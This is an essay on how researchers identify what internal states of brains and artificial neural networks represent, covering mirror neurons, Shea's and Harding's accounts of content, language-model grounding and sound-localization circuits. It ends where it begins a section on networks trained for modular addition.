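# How to identify the content represented by internal states of a neural network or brain

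## What it is for an internal state to represent something

Neuroscientists, psychologists and people who study artificial neural networks often explain what a system does by saying that something inside it represents something else. A rat finds its way back to food because cells in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, represent where it is. A language model labels a grammatical sentence as ungrammatical because its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, represent a noun as a verb. Such explanations are often successful. But as the philosopher Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), there is no agreed account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and researchers who accept the same recordings still disagree about what the recorded cells represent.

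### The dispute over mirror neurons

Mirror neurons are cells in the monkey's premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements. They fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Researchers have disputed for three decades what these cells represent. Some say they represent the goal of the action, others the type of grip, and others the kinematics, meaning the positions and speeds of the hand and fingers during the movement.

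The case that mirror neurons represent goals rests partly on experiments reviewed in *Grasping actions and social interaction*. A monkey performed, or watched an experimenter perform, the same grasping act as part of two different actions: eating the target, or placing it in a container. Many mirror neurons fired differently in the two cases. However, *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that movements towards the same object often differ in their kinematics when their goals differ, so a neuron sensitive only to the hand's movement might also fire differently in the two cases.

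An older finding has a similar weakness. Early studies reported that mirror neurons stay silent when the monkey sees a mimed grasp with no object there, and many researchers took this as a sign that the cells encode goals. *The affordance-matching hypothesis* offers another reading, on which the sight of an object leads the brain to predict a suitable reach and grip, and the neurons fire when the observed movement matches the prediction. With no object there is no prediction to match. (Later recordings weakened the finding itself: most mirror neurons do respond to movements without an object, only less strongly.)

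Chatzimichail and colleagues recorded 433 premotor neurons in macaques, 285 of them mirror neurons, while the animals grasped four objects or watched an experimenter grasp them. In both conditions, a decoder (a classifier trained to predict some property from an internal state) could tell the four grips apart from the mirror neurons' firing. Statistical models also predicted the hand's kinematics from the firing, and the firing from the kinematics. But each object always had its own trained grip, so a decoder that separates the four grips also separates the four objects. The researchers acknowledge this and give reasons to doubt that objects alone explain the result, including their earlier analysis in which kinematic features accounted for much more of the activity during observation than object features did. Those reasons deserve weight, but they do little to rule out that the neurons represent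 the action's goal, because the experiment never varied the goal while holding the movement fixed. The researchers use "encoding" only for structure that their models can detect, and they don't claim that the neurons represent kinematics in any causal sense.

Recording more neurons and using better decoders would not remove the difficulty. Goal, grip, object and kinematics tend to occur together, so firing that correlates with one correlates to some degree with the rest. Even an experiment that varied them independently would show only which property the firing follows most closely, not what the monkey's brain does with the firing, if anything.

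### Vehicle and content

An internal state is any measurable condition inside a brain or network, such as a firing rate, whether or not it represents anything. When a state does represent something, the vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle is about, which may be an object, a property or a condition in the world, or sometimes another state of the same system. In a rat running a maze, the vehicle might be the firing of a few hippocampal cells and the content a location in the maze. If those cells fire while the rat is somewhere else, they misrepresent its location, meaning that the content does not match how things are. If the rat then sets off in the wrong direction, the misrepresentation explains why.

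It must be possible to identify a vehicle without mentioning its content. Shea compares this to the string "barn", which means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. The letters are the same vehicle in both languages, and their meaning differs because readers of each language process them differently. Likewise, one pattern of firing might represent a place when the brain is set up for one task and a past episode when it is set up for another. So even an exact description of the pattern is not enough to identify its content without knowing how the rest of the system processes it.

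Machine-learning engineers use "representation" more loosely. Harding (2023) observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they apply it to any intermediate activation of a network. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this usage is harmless in engineering but misleading when people draw conclusions from it about what a model represents. The stronger sense supports the claim that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property.

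The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what content it has. Many philosophers treat the two questions as fairly independent. Shea answers them together, reasoning that whatever gives a state its content also makes it a representation.

### How a layered network computes

Artificial networks are a convenient place to look for vehicles because every number in them is open to inspection. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a series of layers. In the simplest design each layer computes

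h′ = φ(Wh + b),

where h is the vector of activations from the layer below and h′ the vector that goes on to the layer above. Training sets the weights W and the offsets b, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The function φ is some simple non-linear step, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. Because each layer works on the results of the layer before, later layers can respond to more complicated properties. Landau and Keren's example is an image classifier whose early layers respond to edges and whose later layers respond to parts of objects.

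Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. Each layer adds to these vectors. Each layer includes attention heads, which compare the vectors of different tokens and move information between them. The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for each possible next token.

Harding divides any such network at some layer into an encoder, which is everything before the cut, and a downstream system, which is everything after it. For an input s, the encoder produces an activation vector h(s), which the downstream system turns into the output. A claim about representation is then a claim about the vectors h(s) across a task's inputs. Brains fit this scheme less neatly because their connections also run backwards and sideways, but one can still ask which later processes a given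 state affects.

### Candidate vehicles

The oldest candidate is the single neuron, or the single unit in an artificial network. Research on mirror neurons began at this level but has had limited success there. By Chatzimichail and colleagues' measure, only 67 of 240 mirror neurons responded to the four grips in a similar order when the monkey acted and when it watched. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor* reports that, for other actions, about 20% of the neurons shared a code between acting and watching, and only for part of the time. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises an essay in which Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan reject the assumption that the spiking of individual neurons is fundamental to representation in the brain.

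A second possibility is that the pattern of activity across a population represents the grip. In the monkeys, information about grip was spread widely. After the researchers excluded the most selective two thirds of the mirror neurons, a decoder trained on the rest still did better than chance, both while the hand was moving and while it held the object. The pattern also changed during the grasp. A decoder trained on one moment usually failed on distant moments, so if a population pattern represents the grip, different patterns must do so at different times. The team recorded the neurons in separate sessions and pooled them afterwards, so the "population" is partly a construction of the analysis.

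We can also treat the activity of n neurons or units as a point in an n-dimensional space. A vehicle might be a direction in that space. If v is a vector of length one, the sum v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ measures how far the state h lies along v. Many units can contribute to this sum even if none matters much alone. Several directions together span a subspace. Ten directions that captured 67.2% of the variance in the mirror neurons' activity during observation captured 26.7% of it during execution, so the two conditions partly overlap. The choice of vehicle also affected decoding from one condition to the other. For neurons whose responses did not match between acting and watching, decoding from raw activity was not significantly better than chance, but it was after the researchers projected the activity onto directions chosen to align the two conditions. This does not establish whether anything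 in the monkey's brain performs such a projection.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory proposes that directions are one of several kinds of representational vehicle in transformers. Another is the distance between activations, which attention heads can use because they compare vectors. A network without such an operation might contain the same distances but be unable to use them.

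Directions raise the practical problem of which ones to examine, and researchers often turn to a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a long menu of directions, using only a few for any one input. It approximates each vector as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where the directions d₁ to dₘ stay fixed after training and the strengths f₁ to fₘ depend on the input. The number m is usually much larger than the number of units in h. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises non-zero strengths, so most of the strengths are zero on any given input. Each direction, together with its strength, is called a feature, and researchers usually label it by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. A feature that is strong only for text about bridges is a natural candidate for representing bridges. But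 the menu belongs to the autoencoder, and it takes a separate test to show that the original network's later layers respond to that direction as a unit.

### Theories of what fixes content

Suppose the vehicle is settled. Something must still make it the case that it represents, say, the grip and not the object.

Informational theories start from correlation. In the weak sense now common, a state A indicates a condition B when A makes B more probable, so that P(B | A) > P(B). Smoke at a window, for example, indicates a fire in the house. Fred Dretske, who applied information theory to the problem of content, required A to make B certain, so that P(B | A) = 1. But every state indicates many things. A state that makes an eagle probable makes "an eagle or a crow" at least as probable, and if that were its content, a crow could never set it off by mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction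 problem. In Dretske's later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can acquire this function when an animal learns to act on it because of what it indicates.

Function-based theories rely more on what a state is for. For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on its consumer, the subsystem or animal that acts on it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies her terms to monkeys' alarm calls, where a call means the circumstance in which the hearer's response would help the hearer survive. Karen Neander instead bases content on what a component has the function of responding to, which for a toad's prey-detecting cells is small, dark, moving things. Learned states are a problem for theories that rely on natural selection. Millikan replies that these states inherit functions from the learning mechanism that produced them, but Shea objects that a general-purpose mechanism's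 function is too general to give each of its products a specific one.

Theories of structural correspondence take maps as their model. Distances between dots on a map mirror distances between towns, and Paul Churchland and others have argued that relations among internal states can mirror relations among things in the same way. But such correspondences are easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some mapping.

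According to functional-role theories, a state gets its content from its links to other states. For example, a person's concept of a dog is about dogs because seeing something brown and furry triggers it, and because it leads to the thought that the thing might bite. If all such links help determine content, a change anywhere in the system changes the content of every state in it. Attempts to specify which links determine content have had little success outside logic.

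Shea combines a task function with a relation that the system can exploit. A task function is roughly an outcome that the system produces robustly and that selection, learning, survival or design explains. His simplest illustration is a wheeled device that travels along a line to a power source. Its component r correlates with the device's own position, and its component t correlates with the position of the source. A third component computes the remaining distance, δ = t − r, and a fourth sets the speed as a function of δ. Component r also correlates with the activity of the sensors that feed it, but that correlation helps explain how the device reaches the source only when combined with the fact that the sensors correlate with position. The correlation between r and position explains it directly. Shea calls correlational information that contributes directly to the explanation "unmediated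 explanatory information", and on his account a component represents whatever condition it carries such information about.

The same account applies to correspondence. Hippocampal cells that respond to neighbouring places come to activate one another, and the rat's route-finding is sensitive to this co-activation. Because finding a short route depends on which places are near each other, the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are close together. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have three alarm calls, for eagles, leopards and snakes, which are usually found at different heights above the ground. One can define a relation among the calls that matches the order of those heights, but the monkeys don't use it, so it gives the calls no content. Shea combines two exploitable relations with four sources of function to get eight sufficient conditions for content. He deliberately offers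 no single condition that all cases must meet.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns conditions that many of these philosophers share into tests for language models. The information criterion requires that a pattern of activations carry information about the property it supposedly represents. The use criterion requires that the system use that information to perform its task. The misrepresentation criterion requires that the pattern be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property for some input. Harding's example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb.

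Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Some philosophers want a higher standard of evidence. In another essay that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that a neural state can sit in the causal chain between stimulus and behaviour, and explain the behaviour, without representing anything. They would also ask how higher-level computations consume the state. The mirror-neuron recordings don't fully meet even Harding's criteria. They show that the neurons carry information about the four grips, or the four objects, but they don't test for use or misrepresentation.

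### Shea's procedure for finding out

In section 8.8 of the book, Shea outlines the following procedure, which cognitive scientists often use without spelling it out.

1. Find behaviour that looks purposeful or adaptive, and check that the system produces its outcome robustly and that some process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised it.
2. Work out which algorithms could produce that behaviour, where an algorithm is a sequence of steps over internal variables that keeps track of relevant features of the environment and computes what to do.
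3. Gather evidence about the internal workings, either directly, by imaging, recording or intervening, or indirectly, from patterns of error, interference and priming (the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one).
4. Decide which of the possible algorithms maps onto the processes inside the system.
5. Treat the internal elements that it maps onto as the likely vehicles, and take their contents from the algorithm.

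Much of the work on mirror neurons starts at the third step. Chatzimichail and colleagues state that they did not directly assess behavioural performance, so there is no measured success or failure that the activity during observation could explain. If the monkeys had needed to tell the experimenter's grips apart to earn a reward, for example, one could have listed the algorithms that would do this and asked what each would require of the premotor cortex. An algorithm that predicts where the hand will be next needs a variable for finger position, but one that works from the object alone does not.

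The order of the steps also limits which correlations are relevant. Shea holds that information is relevant only if it could bear on the task and the system carries it in a form that downstream processing can detect. An experimenter with electrodes and a decoder may be able to extract a lot of information that the brain itself cannot.

### What makes a claim true, and what the account leaves out

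The procedure yields evidence for claims about what a state represents. The theories of Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea are attempts to explain what makes such claims true. On Shea's theory, the history of a behaviour helps determine what a state represents, but a neuroscientist can still identify the right content by following the steps without considering that history. The procedure can also miss content that a state has, for example when a decoder fails because the researchers recorded too few cells.

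The procedure therefore does not depend on accepting Shea's theory, although a different theory will change what counts as good evidence. A follower of Millikan will want to know what consumes the state and what natural selection favoured in the consumer's responses. Someone who thinks content is only an interpreter's gloss on the mechanism can still follow all five steps and treat the result as a helpful description.

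Shea restricts the account to what he calls subpersonal representations, those below the level of conscious belief. He sets aside cases where content depends on consciousness, on one state justifying another for the person, on giving reasons to other people, or on a structure like that of natural-language sentences. He expects beliefs, desires and conscious experiences to need a different theory, perhaps more than one. Harding's criteria have the same scope. They apply to components of a language model, so a result about the activations at one layer would not establish that the model as a whole believes anything.

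## Fixing the behaviour to be explained

The first step of Shea's procedure is to find a behaviour that representation could help to explain. Plenty of behaviour doesn't qualify, such as the firing of a rifle. The trigger is pulled, the firing pin strikes the primer, the propellant explodes and the bullet leaves the barrel, and describing how each part acts on the next fully explains the shot. A squirrel's raid on a bird feeder is harder to explain this way. The squirrel crawls along a thin branch, recovers its balance in the wind, gets past the "squirrel-proof" collar and reaches the nuts. Shea calls an outcome like reaching the nuts a task function, and gives exact conditions for what counts as one.

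### Robust and stabilised outcomes

A task function must be robust. An output F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if:

- S responds to several different inputs by producing F; and
- S manages to produce F under various external conditions that affect whether it succeeds.

Reaching for a target meets both conditions. When experimenters secretly shift the target during a person's eye movement, the hand changes course and still lands on it. People wearing prism goggles that displace the visual scene by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first, but after repeated attempts they hit the target again. Patients with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach mid-movement, but they don't adapt to the goggles, so at least two mechanisms contribute to the robustness.

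Deciding whether two inputs are different takes some judgement. A mechanism that responds at both 20°C and 19.5°C has one type of input with some tolerance, whereas one that responds to both 20°C and rising light has two. Shea excludes a ball that constantly shakes itself, even though it will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, because its behaviour does not depend on any input. He does not require the system to vary its means, so a plant that scatters seeds in every direction can qualify, provided that several cues about the season affect when it does so.

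The outcome must also have the right history, or else a designer. F is a stabilised function of S if producing F in the past has systematically done at least one of the following:

- contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;
- contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F;
- contributed directly to S's own persistence, where S is an organism.

A mountain chickadee that retrieves food it stored earlier satisfies all three, but a behaviour can satisfy one without the others. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres, the behaviour acquires a function through learning, although it does nothing for the rat's survival and is an evolutionary disadvantage.

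Shea lists these processes separately because it would be too permissive to say that a thing has a function whenever its effects explain why it is still there. A gas leak would then have a function if it persisted because the gas poisoned everyone who came to mend the hose. He also relies on what actually happened rather than on likely future benefits, because almost any output would be beneficial in some circumstance, and a benefit that has yet to arrive can't explain why the behaviour is occurring now. Finally, he requires that an outcome contribute "directly" to the behaviour's persistence. When a macaque reaches for a grape, the arm movement and getting the grape both help to keep the habit going, but only getting the grape does so directly.

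A task function is a robust outcome that is either stabilised or deliberately designed. The definition includes design separately because someone could build a robot that reliably finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, and no feedback would stabilise that behaviour. Shea sets design aside when he explains how content first arises, since a designer's intentions already have content.

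Shea asks for both robustness and history because they tend to occur together in nature, where learning and natural selection make useful outcomes more robust. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, is not persuaded. He reads Shea as using history to help determine content and robustness to exclude systems too simple to need representational explanation, and he argues that it is hard to establish how the two complement each other. An experimenter can still use robustness to identify a pattern to explain and history to decide which outcomes count as failures.

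Meeting these conditions does not show that a system represents anything. A pithed frog, whose brain has been destroyed, can still use different limbs to wipe irritants from many parts of its body. Shea accepts that this looks like a robust outcome function but points out that the frog may do it with a collection of direct reflexes.

### What representation explains in the toy system

Shea's wheeled device, introduced in the previous section, shows what the explanation gains. Let x be the device's position and T the position of the power source. When everything works, r tracks x and t matches T, so

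δ = t − r = T − x.

The device sets its velocity according to δ. It moves forwards when δ is positive, moves backwards when δ is negative, and stops when δ is zero. Suppose the source is at 10. If the device starts at 2, δ is 8 and it moves forwards. If it starts at 13, δ is −3 and it moves backwards. If someone blocks it or pushes it aside, it heads for 10 again when released.

Shea gives the device a history by supposing that it needs to recharge and that reaching the source has kept it running. Strictly, his definition counts persistence only for organisms, so his other version fits the definition better. In that version, t occasionally changes at random, which sends the device to new places. When the device happens to recharge, t stays fixed at its current value. From then on, the device goes to 10 because going there led to a recharge.

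An engineer could fully account for any single run by listing the stimulation of the sensors, the levels of r, δ and the drive signal, and the turning of the wheels. But a run from another starting point would need a different list, and none of the lists would include the fact that all the runs end at the power source. If r represents the device's position and t represents the position of the source, one explanation covers all the runs.

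The same contents also explain failure. Suppose noise adds 3 to r, so that r = x + 3. The device then stops when 10 − (x + 3) = 0, at x = 7. Its parts still affect one another as reliably as before, but it stops short because r misrepresents its position. Shea admits that in such a simple system the gain over a causal description is small. The gain grows with the number of routes to the outcome.

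### Describing the task too narrowly or too broadly

If we describe the device's task as bringing δ to zero, the run that ended at 7 was a success, so there is no failure for misrepresentation to explain and no reason to say that r is about a place. If the task is to reach location 10, t represents a location. If the task is to reach the power source, t represents where the source is, and moving the source to 12 makes t wrong even though the device still arrives at 10 on every run. A very broad description, such as "keep working", does little to distinguish the contents of the components, because almost all of them contribute to it. The device's history favours describing the task as reaching the source, because recharging fixed t.

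Real experiments present the same choice. People and many other animals have a system in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, whose activity correlates with the number of items they have just encountered, whether these are objects, flashes or tones. As Sánchez recounts, Shea considers participants who earn money for reporting how many items they were shown. An experimenter who only ever used visual objects might conclude that the system represents the number of objects. Shea prefers numerosity in general, partly because the same structure serves all these uses. Testing one version of a task can therefore make a content look more specific than it is. (A description can also be too coarse to choose between contents, as when we say that a frog's tongue-strike is for catching flies, food or small dark things.)

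### Testing what the outcome is

One practical test is to vary the starting conditions and see what the system still achieves. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes such an experiment on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The network's continuations were legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. The team then retrained it on data from which they had removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games, and tested it on games from the full tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. The network therefore reliably plays legal moves, including in games unlike those in training.

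Another test is to change features of the stimulus that should not matter. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, and the model scored 36%. It could hardly have memorised the rotated pairings from the web, so its performance depended on the relations. Yetman uses both experiments to argue against the view that language models merely look up stored answers, but cautions that such tests don't by themselves prove that a model uses representations.

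Neither test reveals the behaviour's history, so one also has to ask what feedback shaped it. Othello-GPT's training made the recorded next move more probable and never rewarded legality as such. But the recorded moves were legal, so any probability the model gave to an illegal move left less for the recorded one. In this case, the feedback therefore favoured legal moves, which are also the robust outcome.

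### What a language model's training selects for

Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting may each give a commercial chatbot a different task. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights again, often using people's ratings of the model's answers. A prompt then asks for something specific, such as a translation, without changing the weights. When the chatbot correctly names the capital of Australia, it has produced a likely continuation, an answer that a rater would approve of, a true statement and what the user wanted. Other answers may fit only some of these descriptions, for instance when most texts repeat a misconception that most raters share.

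Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some of this training gives a model's internal states content about the world. They are concerned with referential grounding, in which a state refers to something in the world whether or not anyone interprets it that way. On their account, this requires the state to carry information about the thing and to have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

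They think the information is easier to account for than the history. People who live in the world write the text, so the text carries traces of it, and most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the history, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. Fine-tuning often rewards factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so states that persist because they help the model answer accurately acquire a function that involves the world. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can be enough in limited domains such as board games, where tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move. They also suggest that examples in a prompt, like the colour codes above, can set a temporary standard of success.

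Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also hold that the way developers train these models satisfies the selection requirement. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the right thing to ask about but maintains that how a model's vectors could acquire it remains unsolved. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure that is not what makes these models impressive, could determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since quite simple organisms have states with content. They are right that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from what gives it content. Fine-tuning has also become much less marginal since they first wrote.

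*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious objection about what the ratings measure. It argues that pre-trained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism? (2024)* adds that people can alter the texts and the ratings as they please, so nothing guarantees that the connection holds.

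Shea's definitions give this objection some support. In one of his examples, a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, and producing that smile is the stabilised function of the clapping. By the same reasoning, if a rater's approval strengthens a model's tendency to give certain answers, the most direct candidate for the tendency's function is getting approval. The comparison with uranium doesn't answer the objection, because it shows how information can arrive second-hand but not what the training selected for. Still, raters approve of factual answers largely because they are true, and where raters can check the facts, truth may be part of the systematic explanation of why the tendency survived. Researchers should examine the cases that raters get wrong, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions there.

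The objection is much weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) give the example of models that control robots, whose training connects images, bodily states and actions with success at a task. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help to bring about a physical result. In their view, CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, acquires no such function from that training, even though it has access to images. They also ask which system has the content when a language model works together with external memory, tools and a planning module. Shea's definitions are about an output F of a system S, so anyone applying them must also decide what S is.

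### Swampman

If content depends on history, an exact duplicate without the history should lack the content. Philosophers discuss this using the example of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He would behave just like the original, and many people find it hard to believe that nothing in his brain represents anything.

Shea accepts the consequence but tries to make it more palatable. He imagines two swamp macaques, one that grasps any grape it sees and one that reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. He argues that at the moment of creation both have robust dispositions, but nothing makes one right and the other wrong. After a little while, one has eaten and the other hasn't, so there is now a fact about which behaviour has been keeping its owner alive. On Shea's account, Swampman would therefore start to acquire contents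 almost at once, whereas on standard versions of teleosemantics, which depend on evolutionary history, he would have none even after a long life of learning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach the same conclusion about an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a trained one. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions. They also consider a model that, by luck, reaches through pre-training alone the same weights that another model reached through pre-training and fine-tuning. The lucky model would have only the contents that pre-training can supply, although the two models would give identical outputs to every prompt.

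This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to identify content from a network's internal workings alone, since every decoder and every intervention would give the same results on both models. It matters less for the procedure, because researchers can usually find out something about the history of a real brain or network. Even someone who rejects Shea's verdict on duplicates can use that history as evidence of what the system is doing.

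### Rupert's objection

Robert Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, argues that Shea has mistaken what cognitive science sets out to explain. Rupert thinks it tries to explain deviations from the null hypothesis, meaning patterns in behaviour that we would not expect if the relevant variables were unrelated. If people read a page and later answer questions about it, the null hypothesis predicts no correlation between the page and their answers. Psychologists do find a correlation and try to model the processes behind it, and on Rupert's view it is incidental whether anyone would call the result a success.

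Many of Rupert's examples involve no obvious success. People who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Some patients believe that they are dead. People throw a broken can-opener across the room, or doodle on a notebook. Rupert expects representations to figure in the explanations. He doubts that we can find a success in each case by appealing to the person's goals, because goals already have content, or to biological needs, because they are only distantly related to acts like doodling.

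Shea replies that he and Rupert are asking different questions. Rupert's question concerns everything that cognitive science explains, whereas Shea's concerns which behaviours count as successes. Calling a behaviour a success does not imply approval, so stabbing someone in the heart can count as one. Shea says that delusions fit his pattern because radical misrepresentation helps to explain why the patients' lives go wrong. He attributes priming effects to properties of the vehicles, not to their contents. He also argues that every science explains covariation, so deviation from a null hypothesis does not identify what is special about representation.

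I think the last point is right, and the doodles are still hard to account for. Rupert anticipates the natural reply, which is that states get their content from tasks where success is clear and keep it when they occur elsewhere. For Shea, two occurrences of a state are of the same representational type only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may well process them differently in a doodle or a delusion. Shea's reply does not address this. It is sensible to begin with behaviour that has a clear standard of success, and then to check whether the state works in the same way in the odder cases before assigning it the same content there.

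### Yetman on tying content to a task

Harding's criteria, described in the previous section, test whether a system uses information to perform a particular task. Yetman objects that this makes claims about representation less general than they should be. Someone with a map of Toronto can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but the map also explains how they get from any other point in the city to any other. If we say only that they represent the city's layout for the first trip, we can't explain the others. Yetman therefore ties representation to robust behaviour related to the represented feature, across all the tasks where that feature matters. Yetman accepts, however, that relativity to a task is not a serious fault in Harding's more practical project.

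The complaint is fair when the chosen task is narrow, but a task function could also be broad, such as "reach the intended place from anywhere in the city". Yetman's alternative also has a problem. To collect the behaviour "related to" a feature, we must already have a candidate feature in mind, and if we choose the wrong one, we may collect the wrong behaviour. Starting from an outcome that the system achieves gives us a way to check that choice. We can then test whether the same state also serves other tasks, as with objects and tones.

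Yetman also objects to defining representation by success. Someone who consistently reads a map upside down will fail robustly, but they still have a map. And a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. The first example is less damaging than it looks, because a printed map gets its content from its makers' intentions, and Shea treats such content separately from the content of states inside a brain or network. The second is a useful warning to experimenters. If a task uses only part of what a state represents, even perfect performance on it is no evidence that the rest is right.

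## Proposing algorithms that would produce the behaviour

Once researchers know what a system achieves, they can ask how it might do so, and there is nearly always more than one possible way. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) set out the usual framework, which describes information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums because addition has the properties we want in a bill, such as giving the same total whatever order the goods come in. It could represent the numbers in decimal or binary, and carry out the steps with cogs or transistors.

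The second step of Shea's procedure belongs to the algorithmic level. It matters for content because different algorithms use different intermediate variables. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in columns needs a variable for the carry. Someone who counts up from 47 needs a running total and a record of how many steps remain, but no carry. The proposed algorithm therefore determines which variables the internal states might represent.

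The algorithms also lead to different predictions. Counting up takes longer when the second number is larger, so 40 + 30 should be slow, whereas adding in columns should be quick because there is nothing to carry. If a researcher derives such differences before recording anything, the recordings can be evidence against a proposed algorithm as well as for it.

### Locating a sound

People and many other animals can tell where a sound comes from partly by using the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. If the ears are a distance d apart, sound travels at speed c, and a distant source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, the difference is roughly

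Δ = (d/c) sin θ.

If an animal's ears are 4 centimetres apart, a sound reaches one ear at most about 120 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the other. A nerve impulse lasts several times longer than that, so it isn't obvious how a brain could measure the difference.

In *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948), Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres from the two ears run past a row of cells from opposite ends, and that each cell fires most when impulses from both ears reach it together. If a sound reaches the right ear 60 microseconds early, the impulses coincide at the cell whose path from the right ear takes 60 microseconds longer than its path from the left. If the sound comes from straight ahead, they coincide at a cell whose two paths take equal time. The brain can then find the time difference Δ from which cell is most active. The algorithm's intermediate variables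 are how well the signals from the two ears match at each possible delay, and each cell is a candidate for representing one direction.

Another algorithm uses only two large populations of broadly tuned cells, one on each side of the brain. Each population fires more strongly the further the sound lies towards the opposite side. Let L and R be the total activity of the left and right populations. A sound somewhat to the right might give L = 60 and R = 40, a difference of 20. If the same sound becomes quieter, the totals might fall to 30 and 20, and the difference falls to 10 although the source has not moved. Dividing by the overall activity corrects for this, since

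(L − R)/(L + R) = 0.2

in both cases. Here the variables are two totals and a comparison between them. No single cell stands for a direction.

Both algorithms could guide an animal to the source equally well, but they differ in which delays the cells must respond to and in how damage would affect the animal's judgements. In Jeffress's scheme, the cells' "best delays" (the delays they respond to most) should cover the range the animal's head can produce. If the animal instead compares two populations, best delays can lie at the edges of that range or beyond it, as long as firing changes steeply within it. Silencing a few neighbouring cells in Jeffress's row should impair judgements about one direction, whereas weakening the left population should shift judgements about all directions towards the left.

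Barn owls can catch mice in the dark by hearing, and their brains fit Jeffress's proposal closely. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi (1990), in *A Circuit for Detection of Interaural Time Differences in the Brain Stem of the Barn Owl*, recorded from the place where signals from the two ears first meet. Fibres from the two ears enter this region from opposite sides, and impulses arrive later the further they travel through it. Its cells respond most when signals from both ears arrive together. Eric Knudsen and Konishi had already found a map higher up, in the owl's midbrain, in which neighbouring cells respond to sounds from neighbouring directions.

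Recordings from small mammals gave different results. In *A Neural Code for Low-Frequency Sound Localization in Mammals* (2001), David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that many cells in the guinea pig's midbrain had best delays longer than the animal's head could produce. Best delays also varied with the sound frequency a cell responded to most strongly, so that firing changed most steeply for sounds near the midline. Antje Brand and colleagues (2002) found best delays beyond the natural range in gerbils too, and blocking inhibition with a drug moved them towards zero. This conflicts with Jeffress's scheme, in which the length of the nerve fibres is the only source of the delays.

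These results also show that labelling a cell by the stimulus that excites it most can be misleading. By that rule, some of a guinea pig's cells would represent delays that no source in the animal's environment ever causes. If the brain compares two populations, the slope of such a cell's response curve is useful and the peak is almost irrelevant.

Guinea pigs may do more than compare the total activity on each side. Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Romain Brette (2013) simulated the responses to more realistic sounds and found that adding up each side's activity lost useful differences between cells. A decoder that used the pattern across individual cells did better. The recordings are strong evidence against an evenly spaced row of detectors in these animals, but they don't show how later stages combine the responses. The answer may also differ between species. Nicol Harper and McAlpine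 (2004) calculated that the best arrangement depends on head size and the pitch of the sound, with two groups of cells favoured for small heads at low pitch and a spread of best delays for barn owls.

### Clocks and pizzas

In artificial networks, researchers can choose the task and inspect every unit. A popular task is addition modulo a prime p, where two numbers are added and the remainder after division by p is kept. For example, 4 + 5 = 2 modulo 7.

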